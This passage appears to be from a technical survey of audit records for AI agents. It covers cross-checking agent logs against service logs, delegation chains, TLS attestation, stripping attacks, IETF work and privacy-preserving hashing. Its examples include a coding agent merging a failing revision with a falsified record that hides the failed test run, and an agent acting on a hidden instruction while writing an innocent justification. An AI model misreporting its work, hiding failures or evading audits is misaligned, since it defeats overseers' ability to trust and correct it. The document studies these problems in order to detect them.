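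Shaw's remedy is to have the service save each decision to disk before sending it, and refuse to answer if it can't. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of fault, no decision that a client received was missing from the chain. Saving took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and the service could give one customer about 58 decisions a second. That is plenty for a coding agent, though all the measurements come from one laptop.

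Sequence numbers reveal some omissions. If a record contains entries 1, 2 and 4, entry 3 is missing. But there is no gap if the recorder drops the last entry or never numbers an action. The numbers are much more useful if the other party assigns them. For example, if the test runner numbers the runs in each session and returns the number with each result, the agent's software cannot leave out run 1 and present run 2 as the first.

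The last run could still be missing, so the auditor also needs the runner's own list. Let $A$ be the set of calls in the agent's record and $B$ the set in the services' logs. The auditor looks at three things:

- $B \setminus A$, the calls that only the services recorded, which are possible omissions
- $A \setminus B$, the calls that only the agent recorded, which are possible inventions
- $A \cap B$, the calls in both, whose details should agree

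Suppose the coding agent first tested c71e88, and two tests failed. It then tested a91f03, which passed, but merged c71e88. After the double charges, the operator produces a record that leaves out the failed run and adds a passing one for c71e88.

| Call | Agent's record | Service's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test run 1 | No entry | c71e88: 210 passed, 2 failed | Possible omission |
| Test run 2 | a91f03: 212 passed | a91f03: 212 passed | Match |
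| Test run 3 | c71e88: 212 passed | No entry | Possible invention |
| Merge | c71e88 | c71e88 | Match |

An auditor has to check both that the runner's results appear in the agent's record, which reveals the omitted failed run, and that the agent's entries appear in the runner's log, which reveals the invented run. If the runner's log is complete, the two checks together show that the merged revision never passed.

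The findings are called "possible" because they can have innocent explanations. In Zhao's constructed email case, the agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. The verdict for that email is "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. Test run 1 raises the same problem if the coding agent shares an account with other programs. A signature from the agent's own key would help solve it.

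The auditor also has to know what each record normally leaves out. In one test, Dai and colleagues' rules flagged 37 of 115 clean records when the only exceptions were those the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a session, which the software records but never sends back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions for this, the rules flagged only one clean record.

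The two sides may also interpret an entry differently. Shaw found 4,548 decisions that the service recorded but delivered after the client's deadline, so a recorded permission to merge is not evidence that the merge happened.

### The Auditable Agents criteria

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five criteria for judging whether an agent's records can support a verdict.

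| Criterion | What the auditor needs to know | In the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Each test run and merge, with its revision and result |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context | Failed runs, retries and requests for approval |
| Policy checkability | Whether the record can settle if the agent complied | A field for the tested revision and one for the merged revision |
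| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | The chain from the maintainer's request to the merge |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Protection against later changes |

They prove that compliance with a policy is undecidable if the policy depends on a field that appears in none of the relevant entries, however many events the log contains. For example, a million entries reading `make test` would not show which revision the agent tested.

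Each criterion has its own measures. One for action recoverability is

$$\text{action coverage rate} = \frac{\text{relevant actions in the record}}{\text{relevant actions that took place}}.$$

In the example, the agent made three calls and its record includes two of them, so the rate is 67%. Someone with only the agent's record cannot calculate this, because the denominator includes the missing call. A coverage rate that an operator calculates from its own log is therefore of very little use. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with lifecycle coverage, which cannot distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that explicitly marking the start and end of each phase might help.

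Their integrity scale runs from 0 (no protection) through 1 (append-only) and 2 (hash-chained) to 3 (signed). Aider's falsified records would score 2, and a signature from aider would have raised them to 3. The scale helps buyers compare protection against later tampering, but a score of 3 does not mean that a record is true or complete.

Nian and colleagues also propose an Auditability Card, on which developers answer one question for each criterion and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. The maintainer should read the sixth answer first. The *Auditable Agents* project page gives a sample card for Aegis, a firewall that checks agents' tool calls. Aegis signs its records and reaches level 3, but its sixth answer is that it has no built-in recovery and depends on outside evidence.

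### Collusion and refusal

Two matching records are weaker evidence when the parties that wrote them are not independent. If the company that sells the coding agent also runs the test runner, it can remove the failed run from both logs. Figuera assumes that at least one service is honest, and acknowledges that the scheme cannot detect a lie on which every service agrees. Using more services makes collusion harder. For instance, to hide the merge, the operator would need help from the hosting site and perhaps also from the registry that distributes the library. Figuera treats this as an extra layer of defence, not a guarantee.

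Kühlewind and Birkholz warn of collusion when the agent's host also writes the audit record. They propose either an independent recorder or registration with a transparency service. Registration prevents the host from altering a record later, but it doesn't reveal actions the host never recorded, so only the independent recorder would help with the failed test run.

A service may also decline to sign anything. Figuera reports that no service has yet adopted the receipts and that services have no inherent incentive to do so. A receipt takes only about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time and less than half a kilobyte, so overhead is not the obstacle. The operator of a test runner might reasonably worry that the runner's signed receipts would be used against them in a dispute like this one.

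The hosting site can prevent a refusal to sign from leaving a gap in the record by requiring the record before it allows the action. For example, it could reject any merge that lacks the runner's signed pass for the same revision. A runner that declined to sign would then block the merge, and nobody would have to work out later what the missing signature meant. Shaw's system has a similar setting that runs a tool call only after an approval is recorded. The alternative setting lets the call run when the service is unavailable, but the agent's side first writes a "gap marker" to show that the call ran without a decision. This is more convenient but provides weaker evidence in a dispute, because the operator's software writes the marker.

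Missing receipts can also be the fault of whoever stores them. As Figuera points out, if a log has twenty receipts but returns only ten, each of those ten still passes every check. The owner can download the whole log and search it, or have services send receipts to several logs and query them all. Neither helps if the agent acted without calling any service, because the owner then finds no receipts, just as if the agent had done nothing.

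### What a reasoning entry can show

A conversation record may include the reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. Suppose the entry before the merge reads "The refund tests pass, so this is safe to merge." An auditor with an independent log of the model's traffic can establish that the model wrote this sentence and that the merge came next, but not that the sentence explains the merge. The model may have merged because of an instruction hidden in a file, and written a plausible justification beforehand.

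Dai and colleagues make the same distinction about their ledger. An entry containing the agent's words shows that the agent produced them, not that they are true. Much of what their model examiners cited from the ledger came from such entries, and in the main set of runs the ledger changed the rate at which the examiners identified the fault by at most two percentage points.

Visible reasoning is still worth having. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that it gives overseers a rare chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. The paper also acknowledges that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehaviour. An entry in which the coding agent plans to hide a failed test is a strong reason to look for that test. Innocent-sounding reasoning is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, because an agent that merged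 a change for a bad reason could also have produced it.

Future records may contain less reasoning that people can read. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the institute, identifies more than twenty ways in which current oversight of AI systems could degrade, and text-based reasoning is among the properties that may not last. Some records already lack readable reasoning. When Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, the model sent only tool calls, with no accompanying text, in all 28 records.

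Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out of their recorder because it varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be something that some providers forbid customers to log. The maintainer could still settle what happened with little difficulty, because the revision numbers and the test runner's log matter far more. The omission would matter if the dispute were about whether the agent had noticed the failed tests before it merged, since its reasoning might be the only direct clue.

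## Adding the layers to existing protocols

The test runner's log could settle much of the payments dispute, but the company behind the runner has little reason to rebuild its service for one maintainer. An assurance layer therefore has to work even when many of the services around it don't support it. How well it can do this depends on where it attaches to existing protocols.

### Where a layer can attach

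| Place | What an unmodified peer sees | Who must install something | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP header | An unknown header, which it ignores | The sender, and any receiver that wants to check or store the header | Requests that exceed size limits; some requests from browsers |
| OAuth token claim | An unknown claim, which it ignores | The authorisation server, and any service that wants to use the claim | The chain of claims, wherever a service doesn't use OAuth |
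| Agent Card extension | An extension it can leave unused | Both agents | Nothing, unless the card marks the extension as required |
| Gateway | An ordinary request from the gateway | Whoever runs the gateway; the agent must send its calls there | End-to-end encryption; recording, when message formats change |
| Attestation over TLS | An ordinary TLS connection | Both ends of the connection, plus a Verifier | Attestation of anything behind a gateway |
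| Registration afterwards | Nothing | The recorder and the transparency log | Nothing, because the exchange is over |

Adding a header takes the least work. If the coding agent puts audit identifiers in a header on its merge request, an older hosting site will usually carry out the merge and discard the identifiers. But many servers reject requests whose headers exceed a limit, often about 8 kilobytes, and hardware Evidence with its certificates can use up most of that. If an agent runs inside a web page, the browser checks whether another site allows a non-standard header before sending it there. A site that doesn't recognize the header may not allow it, and then the browser doesn't send the request at all.

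A claim in a signed OAuth token is harder to tamper with, but only the authorisation server can put it there. The hosting site in the payments case probably issues its own tokens, so it would have to change its authorisation server, even though the site is supposed to need no changes. Some calls don't use OAuth. In a reply to a proposal for an IETF group on agent auditing, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some services rely on cookies or API keys. Such chains are common, since many organisations still run agents on shared API keys.

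The operator can send the agent's calls through a gateway without cooperation from the other side, because the test runner handles them like any other client's calls. To read the traffic, the gateway has to terminate the agent's TLS connection and open its own to the test runner, so the agent's machine must accept the gateway's certificate. Somebody also has to close every other route to the test runner, as Kodathala's tests showed.

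The gateway must also be updated when the protocols it reads change. Ghumare describes how version 1.0 of A2A removed the field that identified an object's type and renamed the task state "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". A gateway that searched for the old name could forward the message correctly but record no status. MCP also changed in July. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls the new specification a break with the earlier standard, and according to minutes of an IETF session held just before its release, it drops the `Mcp-Session-Id` header. A recorder that used this header to group an agent's calls would need another method.

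Only registration in a transparency log requires no changes to any other party's software. However, it happens too late to block a merge, because the receipt does not yet exist when the hosting site decides whether to accept the merge.

So the claim of "no change" usually holds for communication but not for evidence. An unmodified test runner will still run the tests, but it won't sign the result or store the identifier that would link the run to the merge, and the maintainer needs both. The company behind the runner has to install new software to provide them. The hosting site does too if the maintainer wants it to check the result before merging. The additive approach lets them do this at different times and keep communicating in the meantime.

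### Attestation over a TLS connection

Through TLS, the hosting site learns the name of the machine at the other end, but nothing about the state of its software. The IETF's SEAT working group wants to add remote attestation to the connection. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, working-group draft, version 00, July 2026) sets out what a solution should achieve and leaves the protocol itself to later documents.

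Its most important goal is to bind the Evidence to one specific connection, so that an operator cannot relay Evidence from an approved machine. Mihalcea cites the vulnerability CVE-2026-33697 as an example of what attackers can do without this binding.

TLS 1.3 already has a feature that a solution could use. Both ends can derive a value $E$ from the secrets of their connection, and any other connection gives a different value. The chip in the agent's machine could then sign

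$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_C,\ m \,\|\, n \,\|\, E),$$

where $sk_C$ is the chip's key, $m$ the measurement and $n$ the hosting site's nonce. The hosting site compares $E$ with the value it derived itself, and Evidence made for another connection fails the comparison. For this to work, the measured software has to derive $E$ from its own connection. If the approved machine will sign any $E$ that somebody sends it, the operator can still relay the Evidence, just as it could with the outcome hashes in Sokolov's design.

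Mihalcea also wants the Evidence to include the machine's identifier from its infrastructure provider. This guards against diversion, in which a connection reaches a machine other than the intended one. The identifier could also help the hosting site reject machines that the operator can physically access, as a precaution against attacks like TEE.fail.

One of the draft's use cases closely matches the payments dispute. An AI agent that has had a TLS connection open for some time is about to do something with serious consequences, such as start a payment or run a privileged command. It must first send fresh Evidence of its current capabilities, policy and permissions over the same connection, preferably without a full new handshake. Mihalcea concedes that even this only shortens the time in which the machine could change unnoticed.

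Gateways that end the agent's TLS connection are a practical obstacle here too. The hosting site learns only the state of the gateway. To learn anything about the machine running the agent, the site needs the gateway to check that machine and report the result, and it has to trust that report.

### The auditing architecture

The draft architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, with its separately kept but linked records, offers a way to join the evidence from all these places. It defines four types of record:

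| Record | What it captures | Example from the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | The maintainer's request for a fix |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect | The merge of revision c71e88 |
| Delegation | Who gave which authority to whom, and with what limits | The coding agent lets a second agent run the tests |
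| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions, such as a grant, an approval or a revocation | The coding agent gains the right to merge |

An agent's permissions can change while it works, so each authorisation change gets its own record. A reader can follow these records in order to see what the agent was allowed to do at, for example, 14:05, even if the maintainer withdrew the permission at 14:10.

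The draft is unclear about who writes the action records. Its overview assigns them to the agent and gives services a separate "service record", but its definition has action records written at the boundary where the action took effect. The difference matters to the maintainer, who already has the agent's account of the merge and needs the hosting site's.

**Audit context.** The identifiers that travel with each request make up the audit context. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest six HTTP headers, which give:

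- an identifier for the whole task, called the trace ID
- the record that led directly to this request, called the parent
- the agent making the request
- the person or organisation it acts for
- the delegation chain so far
- a reference to the permissions in force

A single combined header or a claim in an OAuth token could contain the same information. The authorisation server signs the token, so an agent cannot change a claim without being detected. But an agent normally uses one token for many requests, and the sample token in the draft lists a single parent, so every request made with that token would appear to follow from the same record. Headers can differ for each request, but the agent writes them itself.

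Engineers already use trace IDs to follow a request through a company's own servers. Kühlewind and Birkholz would build on Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for this kind of tracing that does not cover identity, delegation or permissions. Passing a trace ID between companies is harder, and one participant at the IETF session in July said the method works in closed environments but not in open ones.

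**Delegation chains.** The draft describes two forms of chain. The cryptographic form is in the OAuth token. An agent that receives a task exchanges the token that came with it for a new one, and the authorisation server adds the agent's name around the earlier ones:

```json
{"sub": "user-5",
 "act": {"sub": "agency-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "travel-agent"}}}
```

Here the agency's agent is acting for user 5 and got the task from the user's travel agent. The server's signature covers the whole chain, so the agency cannot remove the travel agent from it. But every authorisation server along the way has to recognise the previous server's tokens, which requires agreements between companies.

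The tracing form is a plain list of names, such as `["user-5", "travel-agent", "agency-agent"]`. It fits in a header and needs no authorisation server. The draft forbids agents from removing or reordering earlier names, but any agent that passes the list on can still shorten it. The draft leaves reconciling the two chains to future work.

Attestation shows where a record came from, and registration in a transparency log makes it impossible to deny later that the record existed. An operator can still mislead an auditor who has only one of the two. Without attestation, the operator could register a false record from an unapproved machine, or could delete a fully attested record of failed tests if nobody had registered it.

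Kühlewind and Birkholz let each deployment choose attestation, transparency, both or neither. They also use "attestation" for anything from an agent's own signature to hardware Evidence, so a maintainer who hears that a record is attested should ask which kind it is.

In another arrangement, each agent runs its own record store and sends its records to the other agent's store over the connection they already share. The draft warns that this requires more trust in the agents' operators than an independent store would. But each side also gets a copy of what the other recorded at the time, so a record edited later would no longer match the copy.

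The architecture is still a plan. Its field names are placeholders, and the record formats, headers and auditor interface are listed as proposed work.

### Finding the fault in a flight booking

Kühlewind and Birkholz pose the case of the non-cancellable business-class ticket but do not work it through. Suppose the traveller tells an agent to book a cheap flight to Lisbon. The agent asks whether "cheap" means economy class, cancellable, for at most €200, and the traveller approves. The agent passes the task to a booking agency's agent, which passes it to an airline's. With everybody's cooperation, an auditor would have these records, all with the same trace ID:

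| ID | Type | Written by | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | Interaction | Traveller's app | None | The request, the agent's question and the approval |
| z1 | Authorisation transition | Traveller's app | i1 | The agent may now book: economy, cancellable, up to €200 |
| d1 | Delegation | Traveller's agent | z1 | The agency's agent may book: economy, cancellable, up to €200 |
| a1 | Action | Agency | d1 | Received a request for economy, cancellable, up to €200 |
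| d2 | Delegation | Agency's agent | a1 | The airline's agent may book: any class, any conditions, up to €900 |
| a2 | Action | Airline | d2 | Received a request for any class, any conditions, up to €900; issued business class, non-cancellable, €840 |

The request from the agency to the airline would have included headers like these:

```http
Audit-Trace-ID: trip-77
Audit-Parent-ID: d2
Audit-Actor: agency-agent
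Audit-On-Behalf-Of: user-5
Audit-Delegation-Chain: user-5, travel-agent, agency-agent
Audit-Auth-State: z1
```

The auditor starts from the ticket and follows the parents back to the traveller, comparing the limits at each step. Let $S_0$ be the set of bookings that the traveller approved, $S_1$ the set that the traveller's agent allowed the agency to make, $S_2$ the set that the agency allowed the airline to make, and $b$ the actual booking. If everyone stayed within their authority, then

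$$b \in S_2 \subseteq S_1 \subseteq S_0.$$

The booking is in $S_2$, because an €840 business-class ticket fits "any class, any conditions, up to €900". So the airline did what it was asked. $S_1$ equals $S_0$, so the traveller's agent passed on the right limits. But $S_2$ is not contained in $S_1$, so the agency's agent widened the request and is at fault. The traveller should ask the agency for the refund.

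The same check would have shown that the traveller's own agent was at fault if d1 and a1 had both read "any class, up to €900". It would have shown that the airline was at fault if d2 and the request recorded in a2 had read "economy, cancellable, up to €200".

The check depends on the approval in z1. If the traveller had only said "cheap", $S_0$ would have no definite boundary, and the traveller's agent could argue that €840 was a bargain for business class. A later dispute is much easier to settle if the agent has turned the vague request into exact limits and asked for confirmation.

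A real dispute would probably be messier. The agency might change d2 to say "economy, cancellable, up to €200", which would contradict a2. The auditor would then have to decide whether the agency or the airline was lying. If the agency signed its request and the airline kept it, the auditor can settle the dispute by checking the signature, but without a signature the records alone are not enough.

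If the agency keeps no records, the auditor has only d1, in which the traveller's agent says it asked for economy, and a2, in which the airline says the agency asked for any class. The limits in the two records differ, but this doesn't prove that the agency changed them, because the traveller's agent may have misreported its own request. To rule that out, the traveller's agent needs something the agency signed, such as an acknowledgement that repeats the limits it received.

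The agency's agent could also start a new trace ID when it contacts the airline, perhaps only because its software does not support the headers, and the airline's record would then not link to the traveller's. An auditor could still find the airline's record through the booking reference on the ticket, but an agent that changes settings or moves files may leave no such reference.

All this happens after the flight is booked. The draft does not cover using these records to block actions as they happen. If the agency had needed a token containing the traveller's limits, the airline could have refused the business-class booking. But the airline would have had to understand those limits and refuse any agency that didn't provide them.

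### Stripping

That last condition is a problem for every optional layer. Suppose the hosting site checks a signed test result if a merge request includes one, but also accepts requests without one, so that older agents keep working. Its rule for a request $r$ is

$$\text{accept}(r) = \text{valid}(r) \lor \text{absent}(r).$$

An operator whose tests failed can satisfy the second condition by leaving the result out, which security engineers call stripping. Under such a rule, the layer stops only attackers who don't remove it. The site may even reject an honest agent whose signature has expired because of a wrong clock, yet accept a thief who sends no signature.

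Whether an attacker can strip out attestation depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who controls only the network between the agent and the hosting site cannot remove a header from inside a TLS connection. TLS 1.3 also protects its own handshake, so if the two ends agreed there to use attestation, an outsider could not delete the offer undetected. Mihalcea therefore asks for a secure way for each end to discover what the other supports.

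None of this stops the agent itself, or a gateway that terminates the TLS connection, from leaving the layer out. Mihalcea also wants "graceful fallback" for endpoints without attestation, but a hosting site that falls back for every such endpoint will also do so for an operator that omits attestation to hide something. Signed HTTP requests have the same limit. The signature exposes a changed header, but a gateway can remove the header and the signature together.

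The remedy is for the checker to refuse some requests that lack the layer. It can do this in several ways, and each shuts out somebody:

| Policy | What it prevents | Cost to compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Require the layer for every request | All stripping at this service | Every older client stops working |
| Require it for consequential actions only | Stripping where it would do the most harm | Older agents can read code and propose changes, but not merge |
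| Require it from any agent that has used it before | Stripping under a name the service already knows | An agent that goes back to older software is locked out |
| Read the requirement from a signed source, such as the agent's credential | Stripping even at first contact | Somebody has to keep the source current, and every checker has to read it |
| Announce a date after which the layer is compulsory | All stripping after that date | Older clients stop working then; stripping continues until they do |

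Web browsers use the third of these policies for encryption. Once a browser receives a site's instruction to use only encrypted connections, it refuses unencrypted ones for a set period. This doesn't protect the first visit, because the browser hasn't yet received the instruction. The weakness is worse for agents, because an operator can make any visit count as a first visit by giving its agent a new name.

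Requiring the layer only for merges is probably the best compromise for the hosting site. Suppose 1,000 agents use the site, 200 cannot supply signed test results, and 30 of those 200 merge code. Requiring signed results for everything would shut out all 200, while requiring them only for merges would affect 30. Those 30 could still propose changes and leave the merge to a person with a passkey. That fallback is acceptable because it is at least as hard to abuse as the layer it replaces, which is not true of an ordinary API key.

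In a chain of agents, the party that has to refuse a request may lose business by doing so. An airline that rejected every booking without a delegation chain would have caught the agency's mistake, but until most agencies supported the chains, it would also have turned away many paying passengers. The airline would lose revenue while travellers got much of the benefit, and this is a stronger obstacle to adoption than any technical problem.

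### A new protocol for agents

Some engineers would rather design a protocol for agents from scratch. Hood (2026), in *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)*, complains that agents' HTTP requests can't be told apart from those that people initiate (independent submission, version 08, 26 May 2026, due to expire on 27 November). In Hood's view, HTTP also lacks the vocabulary, observability and identity mechanisms that agents need at scale. MCP and A2A do not solve this, because both rely on HTTP. Yao and Liu (2026), in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*, agree that today's agent protocols provide basic tool access and messaging but lack the foundations for open use across the internet (individual draft, version 00, 23 June 2026).

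The best argument for a new protocol is that it can make assurance mandatory. If every request had to include the agent's identity and authority, a request without them would be an error, and nobody would have to guess whether it came from an old client or a dishonest one.

But a service gets this benefit only if it stops accepting HTTP. If it keeps HTTP open for existing customers, an attacker will use HTTP, and the service has the stripping problem again. An April version of the *AGTP* draft (Hood, 2026) lists attestation of the agent's execution as optional, so a checker would still need a policy for agents that do not offer it.

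The April version also describes AGTP as composable with existing agent frameworks rather than a replacement for them. That may be true of the frameworks, but a new transport would still need support from the servers, gateways and monitoring tools that currently handle HTTP. Two companies that want an assurance layer on HTTP can start using it between themselves.

At the July IETF session on agent communication, participants had the same disagreement about a different proposal, a new session layer for agents. One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already handle sessions and context at scale, would move to a new foundation. Another wanted the group's charter to calm fears of "rip-and-replace". On the other side, an implementer described the custom code needed to connect dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own transport. Staying with existing protocols also has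 drawbacks, such as the incompatible changes to A2A and MCP in 2026.

The proponents' most convincing example is a traveller with a half-booked trip who says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach the right agents at several companies while other work continues, and HTTP doesn't help with this because it treats each request separately. A new session protocol may well be worth having for such cases, but they have little to do with evidence. HTTP already has places to put identities, signatures and audit context, so the case for replacing it for those purposes is much weaker.

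A similar debate is under way about authorisation. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares recent proposals, including two independently named AAuth. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's proposal would extend OAuth. Dick Hardt's takes a rather different approach and has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. It groups many interactions under a "mission", the goal they all serve. At the July session, another participant warned against confusing a token that shows a request belongs to a mission with one that authorises an action. The same caution applies to audit context, because a trace ID shows which task a merge belonged to but does not authorise the merge.

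### Progress at the IETF

People who want a new IETF working group often begin with a Birds of a Feather (BoF) session, an open discussion of the topic. Wood (2026) explains in *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* that some of these sessions are held to confirm that there is enough agreement and energy, and a narrow enough scope, to charter a group.

In May 2026, Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated a charter for a group called AUDIT. The group would produce an architecture, data models, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and deployment advice, and would leave auditing policies and compliance rules to others. One reader raised an early concern about "quite a lot of overlap" with WIMSE, OAuth, SCITT and RATS. Sato (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, responded with an existing design in which a separate kernel signs the audit record independently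 of the agent and its operator.

On 6 July 2026, the IETF declined the request for an AUDIT session. The public history of the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), does not include a reason. On 11 June, the IETF had approved a broader proposal for the same meeting, *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), which requested a session on how agents communicate, known as agentproto.

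The agentproto session took place in Vienna on 23 July. According to the IETF's draft minutes, the room answered eight questions by show of hands, including these:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
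| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The non-binding votes look contradictory, since three-quarters of those who took a side wanted a group with this charter, but a similar share thought its scope was wrong. Many people probably wanted the group and expected to fix the scope later. The low number of willing implementers is a worse sign, because a standard is of little use if few people implement it.

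Several speakers wanted a smaller scope. One proposed rewriting the charter around passing context between parties that don't fully trust each other, which would bring it close to the audit context that Kühlewind and Birkholz need. Another pointed out that A2A agents working towards the same goal already share a context identifier. A third doubted that anyone had shown how to pass complicated authorisation information safely, and suggested waiting for a working example. The session ended with plans for a new mailing list and further work on the charter.

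AUDIT got its own session at the next meeting, IETF 127, in San Francisco in November. The agenda ruled out presentations of particular solutions. It set aside ten minutes for Kühlewind to explain the architecture, fifteen for use cases from consumers, cloud customers and people auditing audio and text, and thirty for open discussion of the scope and charter.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports a related discussion at the meeting, in which the OAuth and WIMSE groups jointly considered whether an OAuth client identifier names a piece of software or one running copy of it. If a delegation chain named only the software, an auditor would not know which copy acted.

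After a BoF session, the IETF's leadership still has to approve a charter before a working group can form, and the group would then need time to agree on headers and record formats. In the meantime, a maintainer and an operator who want to pass audit context have to choose their own field names and write them into their contract.

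## Privacy, retention and legal requirements

The contract also has to specify who may read the records and for how long. A record that could settle the payments dispute contains the maintainer's messages, parts of the library's source code and whatever the tests printed, which may include a real customer's name.

### What a record exposes

In their conversation-record draft, Birkholz and colleagues warn that prompts can contain personal details, business secrets and passwords that someone included by mistake. Tool inputs can contain API keys, and a database query can return other people's data. Reasoning entries can reveal more than the messages because they may include things the user never said, such as the model's guess about the user's health.

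Metadata stays visible even when the content is encrypted. Commit times and directory names show how a company works, and token counts can hint at what a conversation was about. The envelope's unprotected header shows the session identifier, the agent's vendor, and the start and end times. Two companies that each hold a copy of the same signed record can also match their copies by comparing signatures.

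The audit context exposes the structure of a workflow. In the flight example, the airline could see from the headers on the agency's request which travel agent and agency user 5 had used. If the agency had also booked a hotel under the same trace ID, the hotel and the airline could have worked out that they were serving the same trip. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the trace ID reveals the rough size of a workflow, the delegation chain reveals who took part, and the parent identifiers reveal how the steps fit together. They note that people already use similar tracing data to profile accounts and prepare attacks.

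### Why a plain hash is not enough

Even if an operator registers only a hash of each record in a transparency log, readers of the log still learn that an interaction took place, and roughly when. If the operator registered far more records than usual on the morning after the double charges, a competitor could guess that something had gone wrong. The operator could hide such bursts by registering one Merkle root every hour, whether or not anything had happened, but records would then stay unprotected for up to an hour.

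A plain hash can also reveal the content, even though hash functions can't be reversed, because anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. For example, a log might contain $H(m)$, where $m$ is a test result in the form "212 passed, 0 failed". If the suite has at most 1,000 tests, there are only 501,501 possible results, and a computer can try them all in about half a second at a million hashes per second. Approvals are even easier to guess, since most are some version of "yes". The hash of a whole session is much safer, because a session usually contains long identifiers, timestamps and free text that an outsider could not guess. The risk is greatest in formats that hash each input and output separately, as Sharif's audit trail does.

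The remedy is a salt, a long random number $r$ that the recorder generates for each entry and includes in the hash:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

With a 256-bit salt $r$, a guesser would have to try up to $2^{256}$ salts for every candidate message. An auditor who receives $r$ and the message $m$ can recompute the hash $c$. The operator cannot later find a salt that makes $c$ fit a different message, because that would require finding two inputs with the same hash.

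The salt has to stay secret, so the operator should store it with the message and encrypt both. Each entry also needs its own salt. If all entries shared one, every "yes" would have the same hash, and anyone who learned the salt from one disclosed entry could test guesses about the others. The main drawback for the auditor is that nobody can check the message if the operator loses the salt.

### Showing an auditor only what is needed

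In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the hash chain and Merkle tree cover only small event records, each containing a hash of the content, the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity. The recorder encrypts the content and stores it elsewhere, so a checker can confirm that an event is in the log without reading the content. If the operator loses the content, an auditor can establish little more than that the event was recorded.

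**Single entries.** The operator can disclose one entry with a Merkle proof. For the fifth entry in the payments session, the merge of c71e88, the operator would give the auditor the entry, its salt and three hashes. One of these is the hash of the sixth entry, whose output is just the word "merged", so without salts the auditor could probably guess that entry too. However, the operator chooses what the auditor sees, and could disclose a passing test while withholding the failed one before it. An auditor should therefore ask for an unbroken range of entries.

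Bindschaedler and colleagues also give each event its own encryption key. The recorder derives it from an epoch key $K_t$, which covers one batch of events:

$$k_{t,i} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_t,\ \text{event ID}_i)$$

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot compute the rest, but someone who obtains $K_t$ through a court order can read the whole batch. The researchers acknowledge that their scheme limits disclosure only when the audit is cooperative.

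Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting tool outputs to a named auditor when the outputs have to appear in the record itself. The operator uses the auditor's public key, so that other people who handle the record cannot read the outputs. The parties have to choose the auditor before any dispute, and the auditor has to protect the private key for as long as the records matter. The auditor should also decrypt each entry on arrival, because otherwise nobody might notice until the dispute that the operator had encrypted meaningless data.

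**Separate identifiers.** An agent can use a different identifier with each service, or replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code when a request leaves the company. The auditor then needs the table that translates the codes. In the flight example, the agency, which was at fault, would hold the table linking its request to the traveller's. Kühlewind and Birkholz also propose encrypting the shared identifier so that only a particular auditor can read it. This is better for disputes because the auditor can link the records without the agency's help.

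### Destroying content while the chain still verifies

Deleting an entry from an ordinary hash chain breaks the chain, which is a problem when somebody has a right to have the entry deleted. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, avoids this by computing each row's hash from a digest of the content instead of the encrypted content. When a row passes its retention period, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The chain still verifies, and an auditor can see that the gateway allowed a particular call but can no longer read its contents.

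Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", although the paper describes clearing the encrypted data, not destroying keys. The difference matters for backups. Last month's backup may still contain the encrypted content, and the gateway still has the master key that decrypts it. An operator could instead give every entry its own random key $k_i$ and keep the keys out of the backups:

$$
\begin{aligned}
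c_i &= H(r_i \,\|\, m_i) \\
C_i &= \mathrm{Enc}(k_i,\ r_i \,\|\, m_i) \\
h_i &= H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $C_i$ is the encrypted entry and $h_i$ is the chain. Destroying $k_i$ makes every copy of $C_i$ unreadable, including those in backups, but does not affect the chain, which uses only $c_i$. The salt is lost along with the message. If $c_i$ were computed without a salt, anyone could still test guesses against it after the erasure. aiAuthZ may have this weakness, because Kodathala describes hashing users' messages with plain SHA-256.

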